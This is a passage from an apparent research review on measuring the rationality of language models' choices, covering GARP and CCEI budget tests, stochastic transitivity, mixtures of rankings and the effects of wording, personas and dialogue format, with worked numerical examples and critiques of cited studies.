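Arithmetic slips resemble misread prices. When a prompt states prices as points per dollar, the model may convert them correctly in some rounds and not in others. Suppose a model tries to divide its 100 points in proportion to the assets' returns but mistakes prices for returns. At prices (1, 2), it spends one third of its points on the first asset and buys (33.3, 33.3). Repeating this mistake in every round would satisfy GARP, because the model would always buy equal quantities. But if it reads the prices correctly in a later round, at (1.2, 1.7), it buys about (48.9, 24.3). Each bundle would have cost less than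 98 points in the other round, so the two choices violate GARP.

GARP can detect an occasional mistake but not necessarily a constant one. A model that misreads every price in the same way may look more rational than one that gets most of them right. Assuming that errors are centred on zero is also a bad idea here, because a model that misunderstands the prompt's wording could err in the same direction on every run.

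Mistakes can also occur after the model has answered. Suppose the model puts 80 points in the cheaper asset and 20 in the other, but its reply names the more expensive asset first, and the program that reads the reply records the numbers in the wrong order. The sensible choices (80, 10) and (10, 80) then become (20, 40) and (40, 20), which is the clear violation from the running example. Varian's test rejects error as an explanation because it assumes errors with a standard deviation of 3 units, and this error is 60 units. A significant result therefore rules out only the kind of error the test assumes. Comparing the recorded numbers with the original replies, at least for the choices involved in violations, would catch this mistake.

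None of these tests corrects for discarded replies, because they leave no recorded choice to adjust. Discarding them may leave only the model's more orderly answers. To see how much this could matter, researchers can fill each gap first with the answer most favourable to consistency, then with the least favourable, and report both results.

### Measuring noise by asking again

Varian's method requires the size of the error, which economists usually have to assume. People who face the same question twice may remember their first answer, get bored or change their minds, so the difference between their answers doesn't reliably measure the error. With a language model, an experimenter can ask the identical question hundreds of times in separate conversations and calculate the standard deviation of the answers. Twenty repetitions are enough to estimate it to within about 16% if the answers are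 roughly normally distributed.

Repetition also makes the estimate of the typical answer more precise. Suppose a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 units. The average of 20 answers then has a standard error of about 0.67 units. If the averages are (20, 40) and (40, 20), each is 20 standard errors from the crossing point, so sampling noise cannot explain the contradiction. For the near tie, the averages are only half a standard error away. Widening that gap to two standard errors would take about 320 repetitions of each question.

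The average can be misleading if the model switches between two different answers. At prices (1, 2), a model that buys (80, 10) half the time and (20, 40) the other half has an average of (50, 25), which it never chose. If it makes the mirror-image choices at prices (2, 1), the averages satisfy GARP, but one run in four contains a clear violation. Experimenters should therefore look at the full distribution of answers before summarizing it with a standard deviation.

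Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Suppose that at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) a model has a 51% chance of putting 20 points in the cheaper asset and a 49% chance of putting 34 there. At a temperature of 1, it commits a violation only when it answers 20 both times, which happens 26% of the time. At 0, it always gives the more likely answer, so it commits a violation every time. The measured noise would be zero, so even the smallest violation would count as significant under Varian's test.

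A model can repeat the same calculation error. If its most likely answer rests on a misread price, it will give that answer on every attempt at a temperature of 0, so 100 identical replies are no better evidence of its preferences than one. Detecting such an error requires changing the question, for example by stating the prices differently.

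## Whether inconsistent answers are random noise

Repeating a budget question shows how much a model's answers vary, but not why. Many researchers study the cause with a simpler task, in which a model repeatedly chooses between two items, such as two jokes or two gambles. It may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is an intransitive cycle. The usual explanation is that the model has one ranking and sometimes departs from it at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that many models instead switch between several rankings, each consistent by itself.

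### One ranking plus noise

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of noisy choice in 1927. Every item has a fixed score, $\theta$. Each time the chooser compares two items, it adds a separate random amount to each score and picks the item with the higher total. Economists call this a random utility model. In one common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking A over B is

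$$p_{AB} = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} .$$

Suppose a chooser gives options A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. It then picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. If it answers each of these three questions once, its answers form a cycle about one time in eight, even though its scores never change. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence against a fixed ranking.

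Repeating the questions gives better evidence. If A scores above B and B above C, then A's lead over C is at least as large as either of the other leads, so A should beat C at least as often. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity:

$$p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and }\ p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points. If it does so only 40% of the time, it also violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires it to pick A over C at least half the time.

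Strong stochastic transitivity holds for noise of any shape, provided the noise is independent and equally large for every item. Suppose a model's scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and B but 2 for C, perhaps because the model knows little about C. The model picks A over B almost every time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick A over C almost every time, so these choices violate it even though the model has only one ranking.

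Sampling from a language model adds random noise to its answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that sampling a token is equivalent to adding independent random amounts to the raw scores of all the tokens and choosing the token with the highest total, with temperature setting the size of the noise. But this equivalence holds only within one prompt. Comparing A with B and B with C takes two prompts, and the model may value B differently in each. The researchers therefore tested whether twelve models ranked investment portfolios consistently across prompts. After they corrected for the position of the options, between 86% and 100% of the usable sets of three portfolios were consistent, depending on the model. For seven of the models, they read the raw scores instead of sampling, so sampling noise can't explain the few inconsistencies in those models.

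### Intransitive choices in people

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known human experiment in 1969. One set had five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$4.00. In the main experiment, each participant saw each of the ten possible pairs from a set 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred in a pair if the participant chose it most of the time, and he reported cycles among these preferences.

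Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how a consistent person's choices can form a cycle. In their example, a student's adviser teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. She always prefers to meet the student at the nearest of three places, A, B and C, so her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive every day.

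A chooser who switches between rankings in this way must still satisfy the triangle inequality for every three items:

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1 .$$

The adviser's choices meet this limit exactly. Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices look sensible, but adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce these rates. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations of the triangle inequality at only about the 5% rate expected by chance.

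Noise and changing preferences don't explain every human cycle, however. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) used response times as well as choices to identify some preferences without assuming any particular kind of noise. Response times help because people usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Among the cycles for which they could identify the preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another reflected intransitive preferences. People often accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, then gave up much better odds for a much larger prize.

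### Ten Llama models and the same gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from Tversky's experiment and a later one. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were the corresponding chat or instruct models, trained further to respond to users. They used five sets of five gambles, showed each pair in both orders, and wrote the odds and prizes in six formats. They repeated each question with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 answers in total.

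They then compared two transitive models of choice with an unrestricted model that allowed any choice probabilities. One transitive model required weak stochastic transitivity, and the other allowed any mixture of rankings. For each comparison they calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the answers under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unrestricted one. They treated a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

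Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were below 0.316, ten of them for the mixture of rankings and one for weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model. Six came from prompts that gave the odds as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training that chat and instruct models receive made their answers more variable, but they did not test this.

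The base models' lack of violations may not mean much, because Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders. A model that always chose the first gamble listed would therefore appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time, and probabilities of 50% satisfy the triangle inequality. The Bayes factor would strongly favour a mixture of rankings, because only about 5% of all possible sets of probabilities fit one, and the Bayes factor is higher when a more restrictive model fits. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be close to 1, which is inconclusive. A mixture of rankings also described the base models' answers best, so their results resemble what position bias or coin flipping would produce. Separating the answers by order would show whether the models responded to the gambles at all.

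### Testing for a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test, based on strong stochastic transitivity, to seven open-weight models. Two tasks were subjective: choosing the funnier of two jokes, and choosing which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. The other two were factual: choosing the larger of two US cities, and choosing which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs many times.

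The researchers phrased the question in two ways and used each phrasing with and without an instruction to play a role, such as a professional comedian, which gave four versions of each prompt. They showed every pair in both orders and labelled the items with randomly chosen letters. They discarded any reply that didn't name one of the two letters.

Their null model assumes a single ranking with equal noise for every item. They calculated each item's average share of wins against all the others, then fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts the probability of one item beating another from the gap between the two items' averages. From this curve they simulated 1,000 sets of answers and measured each set's average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity across all triples of items. If the real shortfall is much larger than the simulated ones, a single ranking with equal noise is a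 poor explanation.

The researchers rejected the null model in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. When the researchers repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and order, the excess shortfall was significant at the 5% level in every combination for all 27 pairings of model and task in their table. Its median size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Some of these departures are tiny and were detectable only because the test used so much data.

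The control for labels is weaker. In the published procedure, the researchers draw two letters for each pair of items and keep them for all of that pair's prompts. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, the same item is favored every time, which could itself cause violations. Drawing new letters for every question would prevent this. Unequal noise, as in the earlier example, could also explain some of the violations.

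### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a model in which the chooser draws one of up to five rankings before each answer. Ranking $k$ has its own scores and comes up with probability $\pi_k$. Because language models sometimes say that they are choosing at random, each ranking also has a probability $\alpha_k$ of a coin flip:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\, \frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}} \right].$$

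The table gives the effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often each one occurs. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning the fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable answer.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
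| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases and almost enough in a ninth. Four of the other 19 fits converged poorly. The highest values are close to the limit of five rankings, which may have affected them. In simulations, the method was less accurate when the true number of rankings was five.

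Rejecting a single noisy ranking also doesn't show that a model has several rankings. OLMo 3 7B needed only one ranking for half-lives, yet its excess shortfall on that task was 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest in the experiment. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain its violations, such as unequal noise, label bias or genuinely intransitive preferences.

A model with more rankings can always fit a set of answers at least as well as one with fewer, so Chawla and colleagues also tested the models' predictions. They left out a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing results, repeating this until they had left out every pair once. In most cases the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ranking, even one with its own allowance for coin flips. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small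 or absent on jokes and city populations, although most language models appeared to need several rankings for these tasks too.

Better predictions are good evidence of a pattern that a single Bradley-Terry ranking misses. They also suggest that letter bias isn't the whole explanation, because choosing a letter at random on one pair doesn't help predict the result for another. But a mixture could predict well simply because a model is unusually uncertain about certain items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

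### Several rankings of city sizes

City populations and half-lives have correct answers, so a well-informed model should have one ranking for each. But four of the seven models needed several rankings for populations, and four needed several for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" because the errors concentrate on particular items.

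They interpret several rankings as competing values in the subjective tasks and as confusion in the factual ones. This distinction is based on the subject matter, since the statistical pattern is the same in both. OLMo 3 7B needed about twice as many rankings for city populations as for moral dilemmas, and competing values are not a plausible explanation for inconsistent answers about population. A model can also be confused about a moral question. If it sometimes took the question to be whom to save rather than whom to sacrifice, it would produce two opposite rankings from a single set of values.

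A ranking can make the values interpretation more plausible if it resembles a familiar moral view. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, the most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking resembled the first (correlation 0.68). But one of Gemma 3 12B's rankings protected pregnant women while sacrificing a child in a stroller, which is hard to interpret as any familiar moral view. Chawla and colleagues say they have no independent evidence that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models, and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

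### Who the chooser is

The human answers came from many people, so several rankings are unsurprising. A language model's equivalent of one person is less obvious. It could be a single reply, all the replies to one prompt, or all the replies to several prompts. Chawla and colleagues tested the null model within fixed prompts, but they fitted the rankings to answers from all the prompts and both orders combined. So some of a model's rankings could come from particular prompts, such as those that told it to play a comedian. Fitting the mixture separately to each prompt would show how many rankings remain when the prompt is held fixed.

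Combining answers can also hide inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and four other models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. Presenting each pair in both orders gave 12 sets of choices for each model. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's output, so these results contain no sampling noise.

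In 36 of the 60 sets, the model followed one ranking at least half the time on every pair. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but the mixture test allowed no extra noise, so it counted tiny departures as failures. The low count is therefore weaker evidence against Chawla and colleagues than it seems. For example, probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% break the triangle inequality, although they show an almost perfect ranking. In at least three sets, a model followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed the mixture test.

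When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and their rankings were nearly the same. The ranking from the averages matched none of the 12 individual sets for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and two for GPT-5.2. Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass because it pulls conflicting answers towards 50%, where the triangle inequality always holds. If every set fits a mixture, their average does too, but averaging can create or destroy consistency with a single ranking.

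Even with a single prompt, the share of times a model picks each item can't always distinguish random answers from a mix of consistent rankings. Suppose a model picks each item half the time in every pair drawn from A, B and C. It could be using the ranking ABC in half its replies and CBA in the other half, or flipping a coin every time. The difference would show only if the model answered all three questions from the same starting point. A model that kept one ranking for all three would never produce a cycle, while a coin flipper would do so a quarter of the time. But separate conversations give a new draw for each answer, and within one conversation the model can see its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them.

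An experimenter could get around this by having the model write down its reasons for judging such items, copying that conversation three times, and asking about a different pair in each copy, then repeating the process with newly written reasons. If answers that follow the same written reasons are usually consistent with each other, but answers differ between sets of reasons, the model is probably using different rankings on different runs.

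The same problem affects budget tests that combine answers from separate conversations. A model that switches between rules from one conversation to the next can violate GARP even if each rule would pass alone. A user who receives only one reply may therefore get one that follows a rule the model would not use the next time.

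## Changing the wording, the dialogue and the answer format

A model can switch between rules by chance or because the prompt has changed. Chen et al. and Wang et al. scored each wording separately, so their scores measure whether choices are consistent within a wording, not across wordings. GPT-3.5's average score was lower with reworded prices because its choices under the new wording were less consistent with each other.

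### Passing each test and failing the pooled one

Suppose a model spends 20% of its budget on the first good when the prompt states dollars per point, and 80% when it states points per dollar. With a budget of 100, it makes these choices:

| Wording | Bundle at prices (1, 2) | Bundle at prices (2, 1) | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per point | (20, 40) | (10, 80) | 1 |
| Points per dollar | (80, 10) | (40, 20) | 1 |
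| Both, pooled | both of the above | both of the above | 0.80 |

Spending a fixed share on each good maximises a utility function, so the model passes under either wording alone, whatever the prices. The pooled test combines (20, 40) from the first wording with (40, 20) from the second. These are the two contradictory choices from the original example, so the score drops to 0.80.

A pooled score can't be higher than the lower of the separate scores, because adding choices never removes a violation. How much lower it is depends on the prices. Suppose the model spends a share $s$ on the first good under one wording and $1-s$ under the other. At prices $(1, k)$ and $(k, 1)$, each bundle in the critical pair would have cost this fraction of the budget in the other round:

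$$sk + \frac{1-s}{k}.$$

The fraction is smallest when $k = \sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. No set of prices can bring the pooled CCEI below that value. For shares of 20% and 80% the minimum is 0.80, which the prices in the table reach. For shares of 40% and 60% it is 0.98, so a model could move a fifth of its budget every time the wording changed and still get a nearly perfect pooled score. At prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), that model would satisfy GARP.

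Experimenters should therefore also ask the same budget question under both wordings and report the average change in the allocation. In the two examples, the changes are 60 and 20 points. The pooled test then shows whether a single utility function could explain all the answers despite the change.

Pooling also doubles the number of choices. Two runs of 25 rounds give 2,450 comparisons, instead of 600 for one run, so sampling noise is more likely to create a violation. A fair benchmark is the score from pooling two runs with the same wording. If those pairs average 0.97 and pairs with different wordings average 0.85, the wording probably accounts for most of the difference.

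According to a co-author's summary on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, the twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* rejected options that were worse in every respect, but failed tests of whether their preferences stayed the same across prompts.

### Whether pooling is fair

People respond to wording too. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes experiments suggesting that people's preferences depend partly on how the available actions are worded. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, recount a well-known example by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one question, a person who has just received 1,000 chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the other, a person who has just received 2,000 chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing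 1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second.

A model that fails a pooled test may therefore be no less consistent than a person. The GPT-3.5 experiment can't provide a human benchmark, because each participant saw only one wording. A benchmark would require the same people to answer under both wordings.

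How much a failure matters depends on what the model is for. A researcher who uses a model to simulate shoppers may want it to react to wording as shoppers do, but someone who lets a model invest their savings would not want the portfolio to depend on how a website quotes its prices. Andrews would penalise inconsistency in training, and counts contradictions between paraphrases as violations.

Pooling is also unfair if the prompts describe different choices. Many of the changes that researchers call "framing" alter who receives the money, how well the chooser knows the odds, or whose interests the chooser should serve. Someone with settled preferences could give different answers to such prompts without being inconsistent.

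### Four models and three changes to the prompt

Wang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of prompt design on budget tasks. They tested two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the baseline, each model received a worked example and comprehension questions, then answered 25 rounds one at a time with the earlier dialogue included. Each model completed 100 such runs in the risk domain and 100 in the social domain.

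They then changed one feature at a time. They put all 25 tasks in a single prompt, replaced the free choice of points with a menu of 21 allocations, or gave the model one of 14 personas.

| Model and domain | Baseline CCEI | All tasks in one prompt | Menu of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
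| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The large models scored close to 1 throughout. Qwen's score on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739 when all the tasks came in one prompt, barely above the 0.72 that random choice averaged in the original GPT-3.5 design. Both small models also did worse when they chose from a list, as GPT-3.5 had. Wang and colleagues conclude that two years of progress had removed this weakness from OpenAI's models but not from small ones.

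Personas made no significant difference to consistency in any of 112 comparisons. But when the same models played games such as dividing money with another player or contributing to a shared fund, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7% of 280 comparisons. Occupations had an effect more often (48.3%) than other traits such as age or gender (26.3%). The decision that changed most often was the smallest offer a model would accept from another player.

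These results are compatible because the CCEI measures how consistent a chooser's decisions are, not what the chooser prefers. If a persona moved a model from always spending 20% of its budget on the first good to always spending 80%, every allocation would change but the score would stay at 1. So the lack of an effect on consistency doesn't show that the models ignored their personas in the budget tasks.

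GPT-4o scored about 1 with and without the menu, but in the games a list of options significantly changed the four models' decisions in 11 of 20 comparisons. To check whether GPT-4o's budget allocations changed as well, Wang and colleagues could pool their existing data from its runs with and without the menu, allowing for the menu's five-point steps.

### What the transcript contributes

A model that sees its earlier answers can continue their pattern, so the dialogue could make it follow a consistent rule that it would not follow if asked each question separately.

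Imagine a model that has no settled preference between the 20% rule and the 80% rule, and whose tendencies are the same in a dialogue and in fresh conversations. In a dialogue, it picks a rule at random in the first round and then copies it, so every run gets a perfect score. In fresh conversations, it picks a rule at random for each question. If an experimenter asks ten questions at prices (1, 2) and ten at (2, 1), the answers will contradict each other more than 99% of the time, with a CCEI of 0.80.

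Wang and colleagues' results don't show how much the transcript contributes, because the model can see its earlier answers in both of their formats. When a model answers 25 tasks in one reply, it writes the answers in order, and each one becomes part of the text it continues. The small models' low scores in that format must therefore have some other cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less opportunity to reason step by step.

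The small models may also have matched some answers to the wrong prices. In a dialogue, each answer comes straight after its question, but in a single prompt, a model writing its 17th answer has to find the 17th pair of prices in a long list. Suppose its rule is always to put 80 points in the cheaper asset, but it reads the prices from the next row. If the rows alternate between (1, 2) and (2, 1), it buys (20, 40) and (40, 20), and a perfectly consistent rule gets a score of 0.80. Researchers could check existing data for this by matching each answer with the prices one row above or below and seeing whether the score improves.

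A more direct test of copying would put false answers in the transcript. The experimenter would write the first five rounds so that the model appeared to have spent 20% on the first good in some runs and 80% in others, then let the model answer the remaining 20 rounds. If the model kept to whichever share it was shown, its consistency would come from the transcript. The rule would instead come from the model and the question if it returned to the same allocations in both cases.

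The GPT-3.5 experiment offers some indirect evidence that conversations did not each settle on their own arbitrary rule. Chen and colleagues built artificial choosers by mixing answers from different conversations, and these choosers mostly satisfied GARP. If each conversation had followed its own rule, the mixed answers would have contradicted each other much more often. Copying may still have contributed to the consistency, since at a temperature of 0 every conversation could have started with the same rule and then repeated it.

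The appropriate format depends on how people will use the model. A user who discusses a whole portfolio in one conversation benefits from consistency that comes from the transcript. A company whose software sends each purchasing decision as a separate request doesn't get that benefit, so it would learn more from a test with fresh conversations.

### Why the results on professional roles differ

Wen reported that professional roles greatly reduced the consistency of OpenAI's o1-mini on the same kind of budget task. Wen set the role in the model's standing instructions and ran 100 sets of 25 rounds per role, starting a new conversation for each round.

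| Chooser in Wen's comparison | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, attributed to the original experiment | 3 | 0.873 |
| No profession | 99 | 0.916 |
| No profession, second version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen attributes the violations to specialists pursuing the goals of their own field, such as laboratory safety, at the expense of overall consistency. But the agent with no profession had 99 violations, more than the biotechnology expert. Something other than the roles must have caused most of these violations, and the fresh threads are an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues included the earlier dialogue in every persona condition, which could have kept the answers consistent whatever the role. The two experiments also used different models and role descriptions.

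Fresh threads can't easily explain the very low scores, however, because the agent with no profession also ran in fresh threads and averaged 0.916. The reported figures are a more serious problem. If only three of GPT-3.5's 100 runs contained violations, the other 97 each scored 1 and the average could not be below 0.97, yet Wen gives 0.873. If 88 of the biotechnology expert's runs failed and 12 passed, the failing runs must have averaged about 0.008 to produce the overall average of 0.127. But at the prices Chen and colleagues used, no run can score below 0.1, because no bundle's cost can fall by more than 90% between rounds.

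Wen may have counted violations differently or used more extreme prices. Even so, an average of 0.127 would require a chooser to put nearly everything into the more expensive good in at least some rounds of almost every run. An error in the scoring program, such as treating returns as prices, could also produce very low scores. Publishing the individual choices would let others check.

Andrews cites Wen's finding that roles substantially reduce consistency but doesn't discuss these problems. An experiment could separate the explanations by testing one model with each role and with no role, both in a continuous dialogue and in fresh conversations. If the scores fell only in fresh conversations, and fell equally with no role, the missing transcript would be responsible. Until such an experiment is run, Wang and colleagues' result is the better evidence on roles, although it applies only to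 models that can see their earlier answers.

### Gambles described and gambles observed

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on choices between two risky options. They either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of \$100, or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also changed the order of the options, switched between gains and losses, and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. They asked each model each version of the question ten times, and 360 people answered questions about the same gambles.

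The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually picked the option with the higher average payoff and were little affected by changes in order, framing or explanation. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were much more sensitive to these changes. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did so badly with Wang and colleagues' single prompt, was one of the conversational models, while its mathematical version belonged to the reasoning group. Repeating the budget tasks on both versions would show whether the same training also improves consistency.

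A model that calculates average payoffs will give the same answer however the question is worded, provided it does the arithmetic correctly. The reasoning models' stability is useful, but it may reflect this standard calculation rather than a settled attitude to risk. Such a calculation is similar to the fixed rules that pass GARP at any prices.

The framing measure itself favours this calculation. For each gamble, let $p_{\text{gain}}$ be the share of times a model picks one of the options when the payoffs are gains, and $p_{\text{loss}}$ the share when they are losses. Ge and colleagues define

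$$\text{frame consistency} = 1 - \text{average of } \left| p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}}) \right| .$$

The formula treats reversing one's choice as the consistent response. If each gain becomes an equal loss, that is right for someone who cares only about average payoffs. A 70% chance of winning \$100 is worth more on average than a sure \$60, but a 70% chance of losing \$100 is worse on average than a sure loss of \$60. A cautious person might take the sure amount both times. Those choices fit a single utility function, but the formula would score them 0. Kahneman and Tversky's pair is a cleaner test because the final amounts are the same in both questions.

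Ge and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that gain and loss framing affected people much less than it affected the conversational models. But they scored the participants as one group, and a group that splits evenly in both versions gets a perfect score, as does choosing at random. The participants were less decisive than the conversational models, and in a model fitted to their choices, they chose almost at random when the odds were stated and the payoffs were losses. Their high score may therefore reflect indecision more than resistance to framing.

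Replacing stated odds with a history greatly changed the conversational models' choices. It affected the leading reasoning models less, but it had a large effect on most of the open reasoning models. The switch changes the information as well as the wording, because a history gives only an estimate of the odds. In one of Ge and colleagues' illustrations, a gamble with a 70% chance of \$100 paid out in 15 of 20 trials. Someone who saw only the history would estimate the chance at 75%. If the alternative were a sure \$72, a chooser who maximised the average payoff would take the sure amount when told the odds and the gamble when shown the history. Longer histories reduce this error, and many models came closer to maximising the average payoff with 100 trials than with 20. Pooling the two formats in one test would be fair only if the payoff frequencies in each history exactly matched the stated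 odds.

Most models came closer to maximising the average payoff when Ge and colleagues asked for one sentence of justification, but often moved away again when asked for a mathematical argument. The researchers did not control whether a model explained itself before or after choosing. An explanation written after the choice cannot have influenced it, so we can infer little from this result about whether letting GPT-3.5 calculate before answering would have helped it with reworded prices.

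### A gift described as a currency trade

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tests ten open-weight models on differently worded versions of a simple allocation game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A purely selfish Player A would therefore offer nothing. Depending on the wording, the model advises Player A, acts as Player A in a game described from outside, or plays directly against the user. The table gives the average offers implied by the paper's regressions for six of the models.

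| Model | Advising Player A | Acting as Player A | Playing against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Within each wording, the size of the pot made almost no difference to any model's consistency. The large changes between the first two columns aren't necessarily contradictions, because an adviser should normally recommend what is best for the client, even if the adviser would be more generous with its own money. Mistral Small 3.1's fall from 44% to 16% is harder to justify because it was the player both times, although the recipient changed from an unnamed Player B to the user.

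In another version, a currency trader offers a buyer a discount and receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs match Player A's, but the models' offers were generally closer to zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Again, someone could reasonably give another person half of a windfall but refuse to give a financial institution a discount. A pooled test would count this as inconsistent only because it doesn't account for who receives the money.

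The models may also have misunderstood the original game. Phi 4 justified one offer by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". A proposer has reason to worry about acceptance in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in Cook and colleagues' game a refusal leaves Player A with the whole pot. The researchers think that the currency version worked partly because it steered models away from what they had learned about such games. Some of the apparent generosity could therefore have been a strategy for the ultimatum game. Asking the model what each player receives after a refusal would help identify these cases.

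Personas had little effect on most of the models. Cook and colleagues used 60 detailed fictional people as personas. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. The models often kept offering a nearly equal split and changed only the reasons they gave. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, justified an offer of 45% by appealing to professional judgement.

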